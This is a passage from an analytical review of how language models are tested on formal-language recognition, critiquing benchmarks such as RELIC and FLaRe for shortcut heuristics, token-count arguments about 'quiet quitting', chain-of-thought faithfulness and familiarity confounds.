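| Exactly one marker | 86% | Transformer: 87% / 86% |
| Exactly one marker and odd length | 95% | Simple recurrent network: 95% / 95%; LSTM: 95% / 95% |

Neither check compares the two halves of the string, so the match means that 95% accuracy is no evidence that a network can tell whether one half is the reverse of the other. Looking at its answers on strings with the right format but one wrong symbol would show whether it can. The match does not prove that the networks relied on these checks, since other combinations of mistakes could produce the same totals.

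Jerad and colleagues later evaluated looped transformers with the same accept-or-reject approach. They highlight gains of 4 to 8 points, but these are smaller than the 9-point gap between the two checks in this table, so gains of that size need not come from better parsing.

*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* criticises FLaRe for requiring only a final decision, and also asks models to write out the steps of the computation. Those steps could show whether a model had compared the two halves. But a model can correctly reject a string with two markers without comparing the halves, so the experimenter still has to include strings that require the comparison.

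### Whether withholding examples prevents shortcuts

Petty and colleagues left solved examples out of the *RELIC* prompts partly to prevent a shortcut based on n-grams, which are runs of n adjacent symbols. If some pairs or triples are more common in valid strings than in invalid ones, a model could learn the difference from a few examples.

Withholding examples does block that route. But a model can also work out a pair check from the grammar. In the five-rule grammar for aⁿbⁿ, three rules put two nonterminals side by side, and each one permits a pair:

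- S → A B permits ab, because A produces a and B produces b.
- S → A C permits aa, because every string from C starts with an a.
- C → S B permits bb, because every string from S ends with a b.

No rule permits "ba", so without seeing any examples, a solver can derive the check that scores 99.5% on random strings. For a larger grammar, it would have to work out which symbols each nonterminal's strings can start and end with. That takes some effort, but checking a string of 50 symbols then takes only 49 comparisons, whereas CKY needs millions of rule checks.

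This solver is right to reject a string that contains a forbidden pair, because no derivation can produce one. But it accepts every other string without checking that a derivation exists. If the negative examples are random strings, it could score almost perfectly by giving a valid reason for nearly every "no" and guessing every "yes".

This check would work better on RELIC-500 if its grammars permit few pairs, but Petty and colleagues do not report the number. A grammar with hundreds of pair rules and few nonterminals may permit almost every pair, which would make the check nearly useless.

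Their fine-tuning experiment gives some evidence about shortcuts learned from labels, because the two Gemma models had a chance to learn any cue the sampling left in the data and still did not improve significantly. Cues based on particular symbols would have been hard to learn, because a symbol such as t75 can be common in one grammar's strings and rare in another's. A general preference for "no" on short strings would have carried over more easily from one grammar to another.

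### Inferences from success and from failure

Easy negatives weaken conclusions from high scores much more than conclusions from low ones. A model that scores 99% on random strings may have parsed them or used a pair check. But if it scores 50% on strings that a pair check would classify almost perfectly, it has done neither successfully.

The low scores on *RELIC*'s larger grammars are therefore still informative. The models' accuracy also fell as strings got longer, whereas a pair check gets more accurate, so the models were probably not using one consistently. o3's 70.4% score is a more doubtful measure of parsing ability, because o3 may have been able to reject many of the strings for a simple reason.

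However, a low score can result from a bias towards one answer. A model could rate every valid string as more likely to be valid than any invalid one, but answer "yes" only for the 10% it rates highest. If half the strings are valid, it would accept a fifth of the valid ones and none of the others, giving a balanced accuracy of 60%. Its AUC, the score that Ghosh and colleagues used, would be a perfect 1 because AUC depends only on the ranking. GPT-4.1 answered "no" to most *RELIC* strings, so its score of 53.9% could understate how well it distinguished valid strings from invalid ones. Petty and colleagues scored only the final answers, which can't show whether it does.

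Adversarial negatives make success more convincing but failure harder to interpret. An edited string may break the rules in only one place, so a model that parses correctly apart from an occasional mistake can easily miss the violation. On a random string with a dozen forbidden pairs, one mistake is much less likely to change the model's answer.

### Controls for a sound test

Valid and invalid strings should be equally common at each length. If a grammar generates no strings of some length, the experimenter can leave that length out or report it separately. FLaRe doesn't fully achieve this balance. In the language where each valid string is a sequence followed directly by its reverse, all valid strings have even length, but many invalid strings have odd length. A solver that only checked for even length would score about 77%, by the same kind of calculation as before. When Butoi and colleagues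 chose LSTMs using short strings, the models averaged 76% on this language, with a standard deviation of only one point across runs.

Negative examples should come from several sources, because those from any single source fail to expose some heuristics. Small edits to a valid string keep its length and symbol frequencies nearly the same. Shuffling it preserves the symbol counts exactly, which exposes solvers that only count symbols. A program can also generate negatives that pass a check of adjacent symbol pairs, by building strings from permitted pairs and keeping those that a parser rejects. For aⁿbⁿ, this gives strings such as aaabbbbbbb. Such strings would be a more direct test of the shortcut that *RELIC*'s prompts leave open than its optional edited negatives are.

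Simple baselines, tested on the same questions as the model, show how much of its score a heuristic could account for. One baseline could use only the string's length, another only its symbol counts, and a third could check pairs or triples of symbols against rules derived from the grammar. If a pair check scores 95%, a model's score of 90% is little evidence that it parses the strings. This comparison is worth making even for strong models, since n-gram baselines have beaten language models in some experiments.

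Finally, researchers should report accuracy on valid and invalid strings separately, because different methods produce different kinds of error. A pair check never rejects a valid string, so all its mistakes are on invalid ones. A solver that looks for a derivation and answers "no" when it gives up makes all its mistakes on valid strings. On *RELIC*, o3 was more accurate on invalid strings. That looks more like an abandoned search than a pair check, though a bias towards "no" would produce the same pattern.

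## Inferring a model's strategy from its written reasoning and token counts

o3's errors on *RELIC* fit either an abandoned search or a bias towards "no", and its score can't show which. Petty and colleagues looked for more evidence in what the models wrote before answering, and in how much they wrote. OpenAI hides the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, so for those two the researchers had only the number of tokens.

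### What the models wrote

Petty and colleagues print only one successful response, GPT-4.1 mini's derivation of t30 t24 t24 t23 t4, and describe it as an exhaustive search. But in the shortened version they print, the model lists four places to split the string and works through only the last one, which succeeds. That is enough to justify a "yes", but the model would have had to rule out all four splits to justify a "no".

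The small DeepSeek model failed on the string that starts t75 t104 after making several mistakes. It sensibly planned to break the string down using the rules, but then turned to the string's length and remarked that 41 is an odd number. It repeated the figure 41 after copying out the string, although its copy has 46 symbols. It went back to the rules, found a correct source for t75, and asked whether NT1 might lead to t104 indirectly, but wrongly dismissed this possibility because the grammar contains NT1 → t1. A reader could fairly describe this response as a bungled parse or as a guess.

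The response about the missing t27 is easier to classify as a heuristic, because the model never mentioned derivations.

These examples show what can go wrong but not how often. Petty and colleagues say they don't know how common invented criteria like the t27 test are. All the failures they print come from the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, whose accuracy was no better than chance, but their statistics on strategy come from the GPT-4.1 models.

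### Sorting responses by strategy

To get those statistics, Petty and colleagues asked GPT-5 to label responses from GPT-4.1, mini and nano. A response counted as rule-based if it gave a full derivation, or rigorously showed that none exists, without guesswork. It counted as heuristic if it appealed to something like the string's length, or pointed to particular rules without completing the argument. A third label covered responses that included a program or pseudocode.

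The researchers checked the labels against their own judgements of 62 responses, balanced across short, medium and long strings and across strings inside and outside the language. Of the two models they tried as judges, o4-mini agreed with the majority human label 68% of the time and GPT-5 83%, so they used GPT-5.

With only 62 responses, the true agreement could easily be anywhere from about 72% to 90%. The agreement rate is also hard to interpret because Petty and colleagues don't report how often the humans chose each label. If the humans had labelled 70% of the responses heuristic, a judge that always answered "heuristic" would have agreed with them 70% of the time.

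In all three models, the share of rule-based responses peaked at very short strings and fell quickly as strings got longer. Random mistakes by the judge would make this shift harder to see but wouldn't create it. Mistakes that depend on length are a bigger concern, because arguments about longer strings have more room for gaps.

The labels also group different kinds of failure together. A model that abandons a sound search after trying thirty possible derivations without success and answers "no" gets the same label as one that never searches and just writes that long strings usually belong. Petty and colleagues call the whole category "guessing" when they plot the results, but their instructions to the judge don't fully support that name.

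Petty and colleagues warn that the labels may also be too generous, because a response can look like a derivation and still contain invalid steps. The instructions in their paper gave GPT-5 only the response, without the original prompt, so it couldn't have checked whether a rule cited in the response was in the grammar.

### The "quiet quitting" argument

Petty and colleagues also counted the tokens in each response and averaged them over all strings of the same length. As the strings got longer, the average rose, peaked at about 10% of the token limit, and then fell. Judging by marks on their graphs, the peak appears to be at 4 symbols for GPT-4.1 nano, 6 for GPT-4.1 mini, 8 for GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and 12 for o3. For the GPT-4.1 models, the average token count started to fall at about the same string length as the share of rule-based responses. The token limit is unclear because the paper's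 appendix lists none for any OpenAI model, but it may be the longest output that OpenAI allows.

From these curves, Petty and colleagues infer what o3 and o4-mini do out of sight. Their argument goes like this:

- Correct recognition needs computation that grows faster than the length of the string.
- The number of tokens measures a model's computation.
- Token use falls as strings get longer.
- So on long strings the models are not running a correct procedure.

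They then argue by analogy that the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini has probably shifted to guessing, because these models' curves look like those for the GPT-4.1 models, whose visible reasoning shifts this way. They call this shift "quiet quitting", after the workplace term for doing as little as possible without resigning. They write in the discussion that the reasoning models must be doing this, but in a caption only that the similar curves suggest it.

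Accuracy near chance on the largest grammars already shows that the models weren't running a correct procedure, so token counts are more useful for working out how they fail. As strings get longer, a model that keeps applying the rules but makes more and more mistakes should write more, while one that stops applying them should write less.

### How much work a string needs

The bounds behind the first step describe the hardest strings of each length, and many strings in the test may be easy. Petty and colleagues could reply that they drew their grammars at random, so there is no special structure to exploit, and that CKY does the same amount of work for every string of a given length. This reply is reasonable for valid strings, because longer ones need longer derivations. Deriving a string of 8 symbols takes 15 steps and deriving one of 50 takes 99, so even a model that always picked the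 right rule first would have to write more for the longer string.

It is a weaker reply for invalid strings, which a solver can sometimes reject by finding one forbidden pair of neighbours. Suppose a grammar permits 70% of all pairs, and a careful solver fills in a CKY chart only if a string passes the pair check. For random strings, treating the pairs as independent, the work looks like this:

| String length | Splits in a full chart | Random strings that pass the pair check | Average splits per random string |
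|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 34% | 3.4 |
| 8 | 84 | 8.2% | 6.9 |
| 12 | 286 | 2.0% | 5.7 |
| 20 | 1,330 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 50 | 20,825 | under 0.00001% | under 0.001 |

This solver never makes a mistake, yet its average work on invalid strings peaks at about 8 symbols and then drops to almost zero. This pattern closely resembles the curves that Petty and colleagues interpret as quitting.

The models clearly differed from this solver, which would have classified every string correctly. The example shows only that falling token use on invalid strings is not evidence that a model is giving up. If the *RELIC* grammars permit nearly all pairs, few strings could be rejected with few tokens, and the objection would matter less.

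Petty and colleagues report only the average token count across valid and invalid strings, which hides the most useful information. If token counts fell only for invalid strings, the models might have been finding quick reasons to reject them. Giving up would be a much better explanation if counts also fell for valid strings, because there is no similarly quick way to justify a "yes". The mix of valid and invalid strings also changes with length, but most grammars have nearly a full set of both, so this change alone probably can't explain a large fall in the average.

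The average also combines all the grammars, from small ones to those with almost 500 pair rules. Token counts might keep rising with length on small grammars, where models do well, and fall only on large ones. The theory predicts that work also grows with grammar size, but Petty and colleagues don't plot token counts against size.

### What a token count measures

The argument for counting tokens is that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out more steps in sequence only by writing more. But because it does a lot of work in parallel for each token, the number of tokens that theory requires may grow only slightly faster than string length. Petty and colleagues compare token use with a cubic curve, which is a very steep standard, and they fit it only to the points before the peak, a handful of short lengths. Even so, theory requires token use to keep rising with string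 length, and the models' token use fell after the peak.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether token counts track difficulty. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, trained a transformer with about 380 million parameters to solve mazes by first writing out every operation of A\*, a standard search algorithm. They then compared the length of its working with the number of operations A\* needed. The training set had 500,000 mazes from one generator. On new mazes from that generator, the model found a valid path 80% of the time and the two roughly matched. On mazes from a differently structured generator, the relationship disappeared. On 100 grids with no walls, the model solved only five, and it sometimes wrote until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

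Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning length depends on how closely a problem resembles the training data, rather than on how much work the problem needs. Their model was small and trained only to imitate one algorithm. It also failed on nearly all the empty grids, so the lengths on those grids mostly show how it behaves when it fails.

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found a closer relationship for GPT-OSS, a pair of open reasoning models from OpenAI. It compared the models' token counts on arithmetic problems with the time people take to solve them. For example, people took significantly longer on problems that involved carrying a digit when the problems were written in numerals, but not when they were written in words. The larger model, with 120 billion parameters, also wrote significantly more on numeric problems with carrying, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Arithmetic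 is a very familiar task, so this result is compatible with the maze experiment. The task in *RELIC* is between the two in familiarity, since the method is in textbooks but the grammars are new.

Both findings concern whether a longer text means more useful computation. The quitting argument assumes only that too short a text rules out a long computation. This is a safer inference, because a model can pad its answer with tokens that contribute nothing but can't take thousands of dependent steps without writing. Even so, a fall in token count from its peak could partly be a loss of padding. Showing that a text is too short would require comparing its length with what a correct solution needs, such as the 99 steps it takes to derive a 50-symbol string.

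### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

The strategy labels are informative only if the models' text reflected how they reached their answers. Petty and colleagues think it probably did. They argue that written reasoning differs from the underlying computation mostly when researchers have trained or prompted a model in a way that encourages this, and they cite *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) as finding few such problems elsewhere.

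Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter language model on eight ordinary sets of multiple-choice questions, with no attempt to mislead it. They cut its reasoning short at various points, inserted mistakes, reworded it, or replaced it with rows of dots to see whether the answer changed. On algebra word problems, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On three sets of school science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, so on those sets the model's answer was usually fixed before it wrote anything. On most of the tasks, larger models relied less on their reasoning.

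The rows of dots didn't improve accuracy on any task, so the model wasn't using the extra tokens for useful computation unrelated to the words. This supports using its written reasoning to infer its strategy.

The difficulty of the problems is a better argument than the citation for trusting the written reasoning in *RELIC*. A model that answers immediately almost certainly can't solve every such problem, so if a model reliably solves the hard ones, its written steps must help it reach the answers. The algebra results fit this explanation, since the model got only 28% of the problems right without reasoning and 43% with it. On the easiest science questions, it got 96% either way.

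But this argument applies only to successes. GPT-4.1 mini answered "yes" to nearly every string of 50 symbols, so its answer could be predicted from the length alone. If it gives a different reason each time, those reasons probably did not produce the answer. Labelling such a response as a heuristic may be correct even if the model used a different heuristic from the one it describes.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a similar split between easy and hard questions in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and the larger GPT-OSS model. They trained probes to predict the model's final answer from its internal activity at each point in its reasoning. They also interrupted the model to make it answer immediately, and had a different language model judge whether the text so far had reached a final answer.

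On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probes could predict the answer almost from the beginning, long before it appeared in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer became readable inside the model and in the text at closer to the same pace. Boppana and colleagues measured the average gap between the two rates, where zero means that they rise together:

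| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion parameters | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The match on hard questions is very good for DeepSeek-R1 and moderate for GPT-OSS. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident cut token use by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Much of what these models write on easy questions is padding, which is another reason not to treat token counts as a direct measure of computation.

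The same method could test for quitting more directly than token counts can. If an open model gives up on long strings, a probe should be able to predict its final "yes" or "no" near the start of its reasoning. On short strings that the model parses correctly, the probe should be able to predict the answer only near the end of the derivation. The test requires access to the model's internal activity, so nobody outside OpenAI could run it on o3.

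A model's written reasoning can also be incomplete and still affect its answer. In some experiments, researchers put a hint to the answer in the question and call the reasoning unfaithful if the model uses the hint without mentioning it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces all of the written reasoning in such cases with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning counts as faithful by this second measure, because the model depended on it. A *RELIC* response could likewise be a real but partial record of the model's reasoning, giving a correct derivation but omitting the search that led to it.

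### The same dispute about puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reported the same rise and fall in tokens on four puzzles, and the replies to it raise most of the questions that apply to *RELIC*. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In another, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there.

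The models included DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. Accuracy fell for all of them as the puzzles grew, eventually to almost zero. Token use rose with difficulty, then fell near the point where accuracy collapsed. At that point the models were usually using far fewer tokens than their limit, which was 64,000 for Claude and DeepSeek. The fall in token use was sharpest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted this fall as a sign of a fundamental limit on how these models scale their reasoning.

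Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test itself caused many of the failures. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the original experiment marked models wrong for not solving such puzzles. Tower of Hanoi solutions can also be very long, and in a replication by someone else, a model stopped listing moves, writing "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, instead of a list of its 32,767 moves, they nearly always succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though there were few trials.

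The point about unsolvable puzzles is correct. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues limited River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. They noted that models mostly failed from three pairs on, though the three-pair puzzle takes just 11 crossings to solve.

The point about space explains much less. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, but most models collapsed before nine. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models stop early because they misjudge how much they can write. That could explain why a list of moves breaks off, but not why it contains a wrong move, and Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255.

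Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the space explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at about eight disks. They also found that total tokens were a misleading measure of effort, because an attempt that goes wrong early ends early and uses few tokens. Tokens per request were more reliable, and these also rose with difficulty, then fell once the puzzle was too hard for the model. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse but kept using many tokens, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

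On River Crossing, the same model solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four. Puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat that held three were the hardest, and the model used the most tokens on them. The number of pairs was therefore a poor predictor of difficulty, as string length can be in *RELIC*.

An early mistake could also shorten responses in *RELIC*. The DeepSeek model rejected a 46-symbol string after considering only two symbols, because it wrongly concluded that t104 couldn't follow t75. A model that made such mistakes more often on larger problems would write less on average, even if it never gave up.

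### Telling inability from stopping too soon

Petty and colleagues write that the models quit on problems they could solve with better strategies. This is a claim about unwillingness, which for a model means only that it stops although further work would have given the right answer. Their cubic curve points the other way. Suppose each model used 10% of its limit at its peak, and a correct procedure would have continued from there at a steady rate of growth. This is the share of the limit it would need at 50 symbols:

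| If tokens grow with | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| length^1.19 | 202% | 125% | 89% | 55% |
| length^1.5 | 442% | 241% | 156% | 85% |
| length^3 | about 19,500% | about 5,800% | about 2,400% | about 720% |

If the cubic curve is right, none of these models could have finished, so stopping early made no difference. At the slowest of the three rates, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 would have had room to finish, but nano and mini would not. The unused 90% of the limit is therefore not enough to show that the models could have succeeded.

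The most direct test is to change how much a model writes and see whether its accuracy changes. *Reasoning Effort and Problem Complexity* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2025) did this with Tents, a puzzle in which a player places tents next to trees on a grid according to fixed rules. Tents suits this test because a known algorithm solves it in time proportional to the number of squares. o3-mini's token use peaked at about 100 squares and then declined, which didn't happen with the other models. With its effort setting on high, o3-mini wrote more and solved larger puzzles, up to 10 by 10, so on lower settings it had been failing puzzles it was able to solve. No model solved any puzzle above that size.

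A similar test of *RELIC* would give o3 the same long strings at each effort setting and check that it wrote more at the higher ones. If accuracy rose, stopping too soon would explain at least some of its errors. If o3 wrote far more and did no better, as happened with the paired copies of Gemini, it would be more likely that the model is unable to do the task.

Another test is to give the model the algorithm so that it only has to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues tried this with the Tower of Hanoi and with Checker Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers, and the models' accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as without the algorithm. The Hanoi result is fairly good evidence that the models couldn't execute a long procedure reliably, although they probably knew the algorithm already. The Checker Jumping result is weaker evidence because the supplied algorithm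 tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends, so following it still requires a search that may be much longer than the solution.

CKY would be better for this purpose because every entry in its chart has one correct value. An experimenter could put the algorithm in the prompt, ask for the complete chart, and have a program check it. A wrong entry would be a slip, and an unfinished chart would show that the model had stopped. Even a very accurate model is likely to slip on long strings. A model that got 99.99% of rule checks right would have about a 0.2% chance of making no mistakes in the 62,475 checks needed for a 50-letter string under the five-rule grammar. Not every mistake would change the answer, and a model might correct some, but larger grammars need many more checks.

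The easiest test, which Petty and colleagues could run on the responses they already have, is to split the token counts by whether the string was valid and whether the model answered correctly. Falling counts on valid strings that a model wrongly rejected would suggest that it gave up or made an early mistake, and reading the GPT-4.1 models' responses could show which happened in those models. Falling counts on invalid strings that a model correctly rejected could just mean that it quickly found a good reason to reject them.

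## Separating rule use from familiarity with known languages

A model that recognises a textbook language such as aⁿbⁿ can answer without applying the grammar in its prompt. A model can also draw on its rough prior knowledge of what words like "if" and "repeat" mean in rules, and on solutions it has probably seen to standard exercises, such as building an automaton for strings that end in ab.

When a model does well on familiar problems and badly on new ones, we can conclude that it was relying on memory only if the new problems are no harder in other ways. *RELIC* draws its grammars at random, which makes its languages new, but it includes no familiar languages for comparison. Other researchers have used random automata, unpublished exercises, meaningless keywords and invented vocabularies to make problems unfamiliar.

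### Random automata with three states

*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) tests 25 language models on problems designed to be new but as simple as possible. The problems use random three-state automata over the letters a, b and c, and there are two tasks. The models do not see the automaton, so both tasks require them to infer a rule, whereas *RELIC* supplies the rules.

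In the completion task, the model receives 30 ten-letter strings that the automaton accepts, followed by the first five letters of a new string. It has to add one to five letters so that the automaton accepts the whole string.

In the transducer task, the automaton writes a 1 after each letter if it accepts the string so far, and a 0 if it doesn't. The model sees 30 letters and the first 29 outputs, and has to predict the last output. A shorter example, for the language of strings with an even number of a's, is a0b0c0a1b1c1a0a1b1b1c1c1a0a, where the next output is 1.

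Gupta and colleagues compared the models with n-gram baselines, which look for earlier copies of the last few symbols and predict whatever came next. In the example, a 3-gram finds two earlier places where a 0 was followed by an a. A 1 comes next in both, so the 3-gram correctly predicts 1 without tracking whether the number of a's is even.

These are some of the scores, in per cent, using the better of two basic prompts for each model:

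| Solver | Completion | Transducer |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force over all three-state automata | 100 | 96.4 |
| 6-gram | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| 4-gram | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| 2-gram | 83.3 | 74.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.8 | 86.9 |
| o3-mini | 81.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5 | 77.9 | 83.6 |
| Random ending, or always the commoner output | 53.3 | 68.9 |

Every model scored below the 4-gram on both tasks. Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models have learned particular languages but "not a general theory of language".

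The 4-gram does lead, but the paper's own results weaken this explanation. The basic transducer prompts asked for the next element of a sequence without mentioning automata. When another prompt explained that a three-state automaton had produced the outputs, GPT-5 scored 96.7%, matching brute force. o3-mini rose to 92.4% when the prompt described the automaton as a house with three rooms connected by portals. The automata were just as new under these prompts, so their novelty can't explain the two models' lower scores on the basic prompts.

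The n-gram models weren't given the automata either, but they predict from the last few letters, which happens to suit small automata. A letter can act on three states in 27 ways, and three of these send every state to the same place, so that nothing earlier in the string matters. Before the researchers discard unsuitable automata, about 30% of random three-state automata have at least one such letter. In many others, a sequence of two or three letters has the same effect.

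The completion task also has a shortcut. One baseline ignores the five-letter beginning and adds an ending that recurs in the example strings. It scored 84.7%, higher than every model under the basic prompts, although its lead over Claude is within the margin of error. Explaining the automaton had mixed effects on this task. GPT-5 scored 66.0% when the prompt described it in textbook terms and 87.5% when the prompt described the house, although both descriptions define the same kind of machine.

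Gupta and colleagues looked closely at one well-known automaton, though the study has no set of familiar languages for comparison. The automaton treats a, b and c as 0, 1 and 2, and accepts a string if the total is divisible by 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a small open model and the 6-gram all did worse on it than on the average automaton, and in 1,000 responses Claude never mentioned sums or remainders. A well-known language evidently gives no advantage to a model that doesn't recognise it. Claude instead tended to find two correct local rules: an a leaves the output unchanged, and a b or c right after an output of 1 gives an output of 0. These rules settle five-ninths of the cases, and Claude got 93.5% of those right. On the rest it scored 43.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

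The researchers also ran a small membership test to check that models could read the strings. They supplied the expression ab(abc)+, which means ab followed by one or more copies of abc, and asked whether each of 100 strings matched. About half the strings had one letter changed. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-5 got every answer right. The test was easy because it used only one short expression, but the results suggest that finding a rule was the harder part of the main tasks.

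Sampling automata at random doesn't guarantee that they are new to the model. The researchers count only 78,786 automata of this size and acknowledge that some may be in the training data.

### Published exercises and new ones

Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, compared familiar and new problems directly. A model had to write out a finite automaton for a language given as a regular expression or an English description. The researchers collected 90 published exercises and made 180 new ones, writing 60 by hand and generating 120 by converting random automata into regular expressions. They also asked 50 factual questions about automata.

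| Problems | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Published exercises | 84.2% | 89.5% | 85.0% |
| New exercises | 20.67% | 59.12% | 29.33% |

Shelat and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to memorisation, but the new problems look harder as well as less familiar. The researchers label 74 of the 180 new problems hard, which for the generated ones typically means an automaton with at least 13 states. The published set includes exercises such as "ends with ab", which needs three states. They give no difficulty labels for the published set, so we can't compare problems of equal size.

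They illustrate the effect of novelty with two problems they describe as closely related. The published problem concerns strings whose third-to-last letter is a. The new one concerns strings whose fourth-to-last letter is a and in which bb never comes before an a. All three models solved the first and failed the second.

The automaton for the first language needs eight states, one for each combination of the last three letters. The automaton for the second needs 17. Thirteen track recent letters before any bb has appeared, three handle strings that can still be accepted after a bb, and one is for strings that can no longer be accepted.

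Size matters because one wrong transition usually makes the whole automaton wrong. A three-state automaton over two letters has six transitions, a 13-state one has 26 and a 17-state one has 34. If a model built 85% of three-state automata correctly, and it made errors independently and at the same rate on every transition, it would get about 49% of the 13-state automata right and 40% of the 17-state ones, without any effect of memory. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and both figures are above GPT-5.1's 20.67%, but the calculation shows that size alone could cause a large part of the gap.

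The study also contains evidence that difficulty matters when novelty stays the same. Shelat and colleagues gave models up to three hints about each wrong answer, starting with strings that the automaton misclassified and ending with the exact error. Every model fixed all its mistakes on easy problems with these hints, but on the hardest group, 39% to 54% of the wrong answers were still wrong after the last hint.

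Gemini's score on the new problems rose from 29.33% to 54.00% when the prompt asked it to explore four standard construction methods. Its memory of published exercises was the same under both prompts, so at least some of its failures came from how it approached the problems.

Another prompt, labelled "chain of thought", lowered all three models' scores. It told them to reason internally and output only the finished automaton, so this result doesn't show that written reasoning is harmful.

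It's also unclear which problems the scores cover. No whole number of correct answers out of 90 gives 84.2%, and none out of 180 gives 20.67%, though 31 out of 150 would. The gap between the two scores is too big for this uncertainty to explain, but the exact percentages are hard to rely on.

### Replacing keywords with meaningless tokens

Renaming symbols avoids the problem of size because the grammar keeps the same structure. *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) does this with RoboGrid, a set of small programming languages for moving a robot around a grid. Each prompt includes a context-free grammar whose keywords are ordinary words such as "repeat" and "when" in the "natural" version, and strings such as v_takv and v_abgh in the "alien" version.

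One RoboGrid task is a membership test. The model sees a grammar and a program, and judges whether the program is valid. Half the programs are valid, and the rest contain errors such as mismatched brackets or illegal nesting. In another task, the model writes its own program to bring the robot to a given position. These are the results for 200 problems of each kind, with meaningless keywords and loops and conditions nested up to ten deep:

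| Model | Correct judgements | Valid programs written |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.5% | 100% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 79.5% | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | 70.0% | 76.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 65.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.0% | 1.0% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 41.0% | 91.5% |

Qwen3-235B's 92% is good evidence that a model can classify most programs correctly without familiar keywords. For some models, the two columns differ a great deal. MiniMax M2.1 nearly always wrote valid programs but did worse than guessing at judging whether programs were valid. A model can stick to the simplest rules when it writes its own program, but it has to handle whatever the program contains when it judges one. Li and colleagues don't give separate scores for valid and invalid programs, so a bias towards one answer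 could explain some of the low scores.

They also conclude that models rely on the meanings of familiar keywords instead of working purely from the grammar, and they describe a sharp decline when those keywords are missing. However, all the scores in the table are for meaningless keywords, so they can't show a decline. The only direct comparison in the study uses a single model, MiMo-V2-Flash, on a third task, in which it translates detailed English instructions into a program:

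| Result out of 200 | Meaningless keywords | Familiar keywords |
|---|---|---|
| The program is valid | 43 (21.5%) | 49 (24.5%) |
| It also has the right effect | 35 (17.5%) | 43 (21.5%) |
| It also has exactly the required structure | 18 (9.0%) | 21 (10.5%) |

Familiar keywords yielded six more valid programs, a difference of three percentage points. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of that difference is about four points, so the result is compatible with anything from a 5-point disadvantage for familiar keywords to an 11-point advantage. If Li and colleagues used the same 200 instructions for both versions, the difference would be convincing only if almost no instructions produced a valid program with the unfamiliar keywords but an invalid one with the familiar keywords.

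Familiar keywords also made almost no difference to the structure of valid programs. The model got the structure exactly right in 41.9% of its valid programs with meaningless keywords and 42.9% with familiar ones. Nesting depth had a much bigger effect. With meaningless keywords throughout, the share of valid programs fell from 42.0% at two levels to 10.0% at twenty.

The experiment is too small to rule out a moderate effect of keywords. It also leaves many familiar cues in place. In the "alien" grammars, the rules still have names such as "loop" and "if_stmt", and one line of the grammar defines LOOP as "v_takv". The model needs some clue like this to write programs, because otherwise it couldn't know which token makes the robot repeat an action. It doesn't need such a clue to judge whether a string is valid, so an experimenter testing only validity could rename the rules too, as *RELIC*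 does with names such as NT97.

Ghosh and colleagues found a clearer effect of symbol familiarity when they replaced digits with rare tokens, but their models had to infer a language from examples. A model given the rules may depend less on what the symbols usually mean.

### New tasks at every level of the hierarchy

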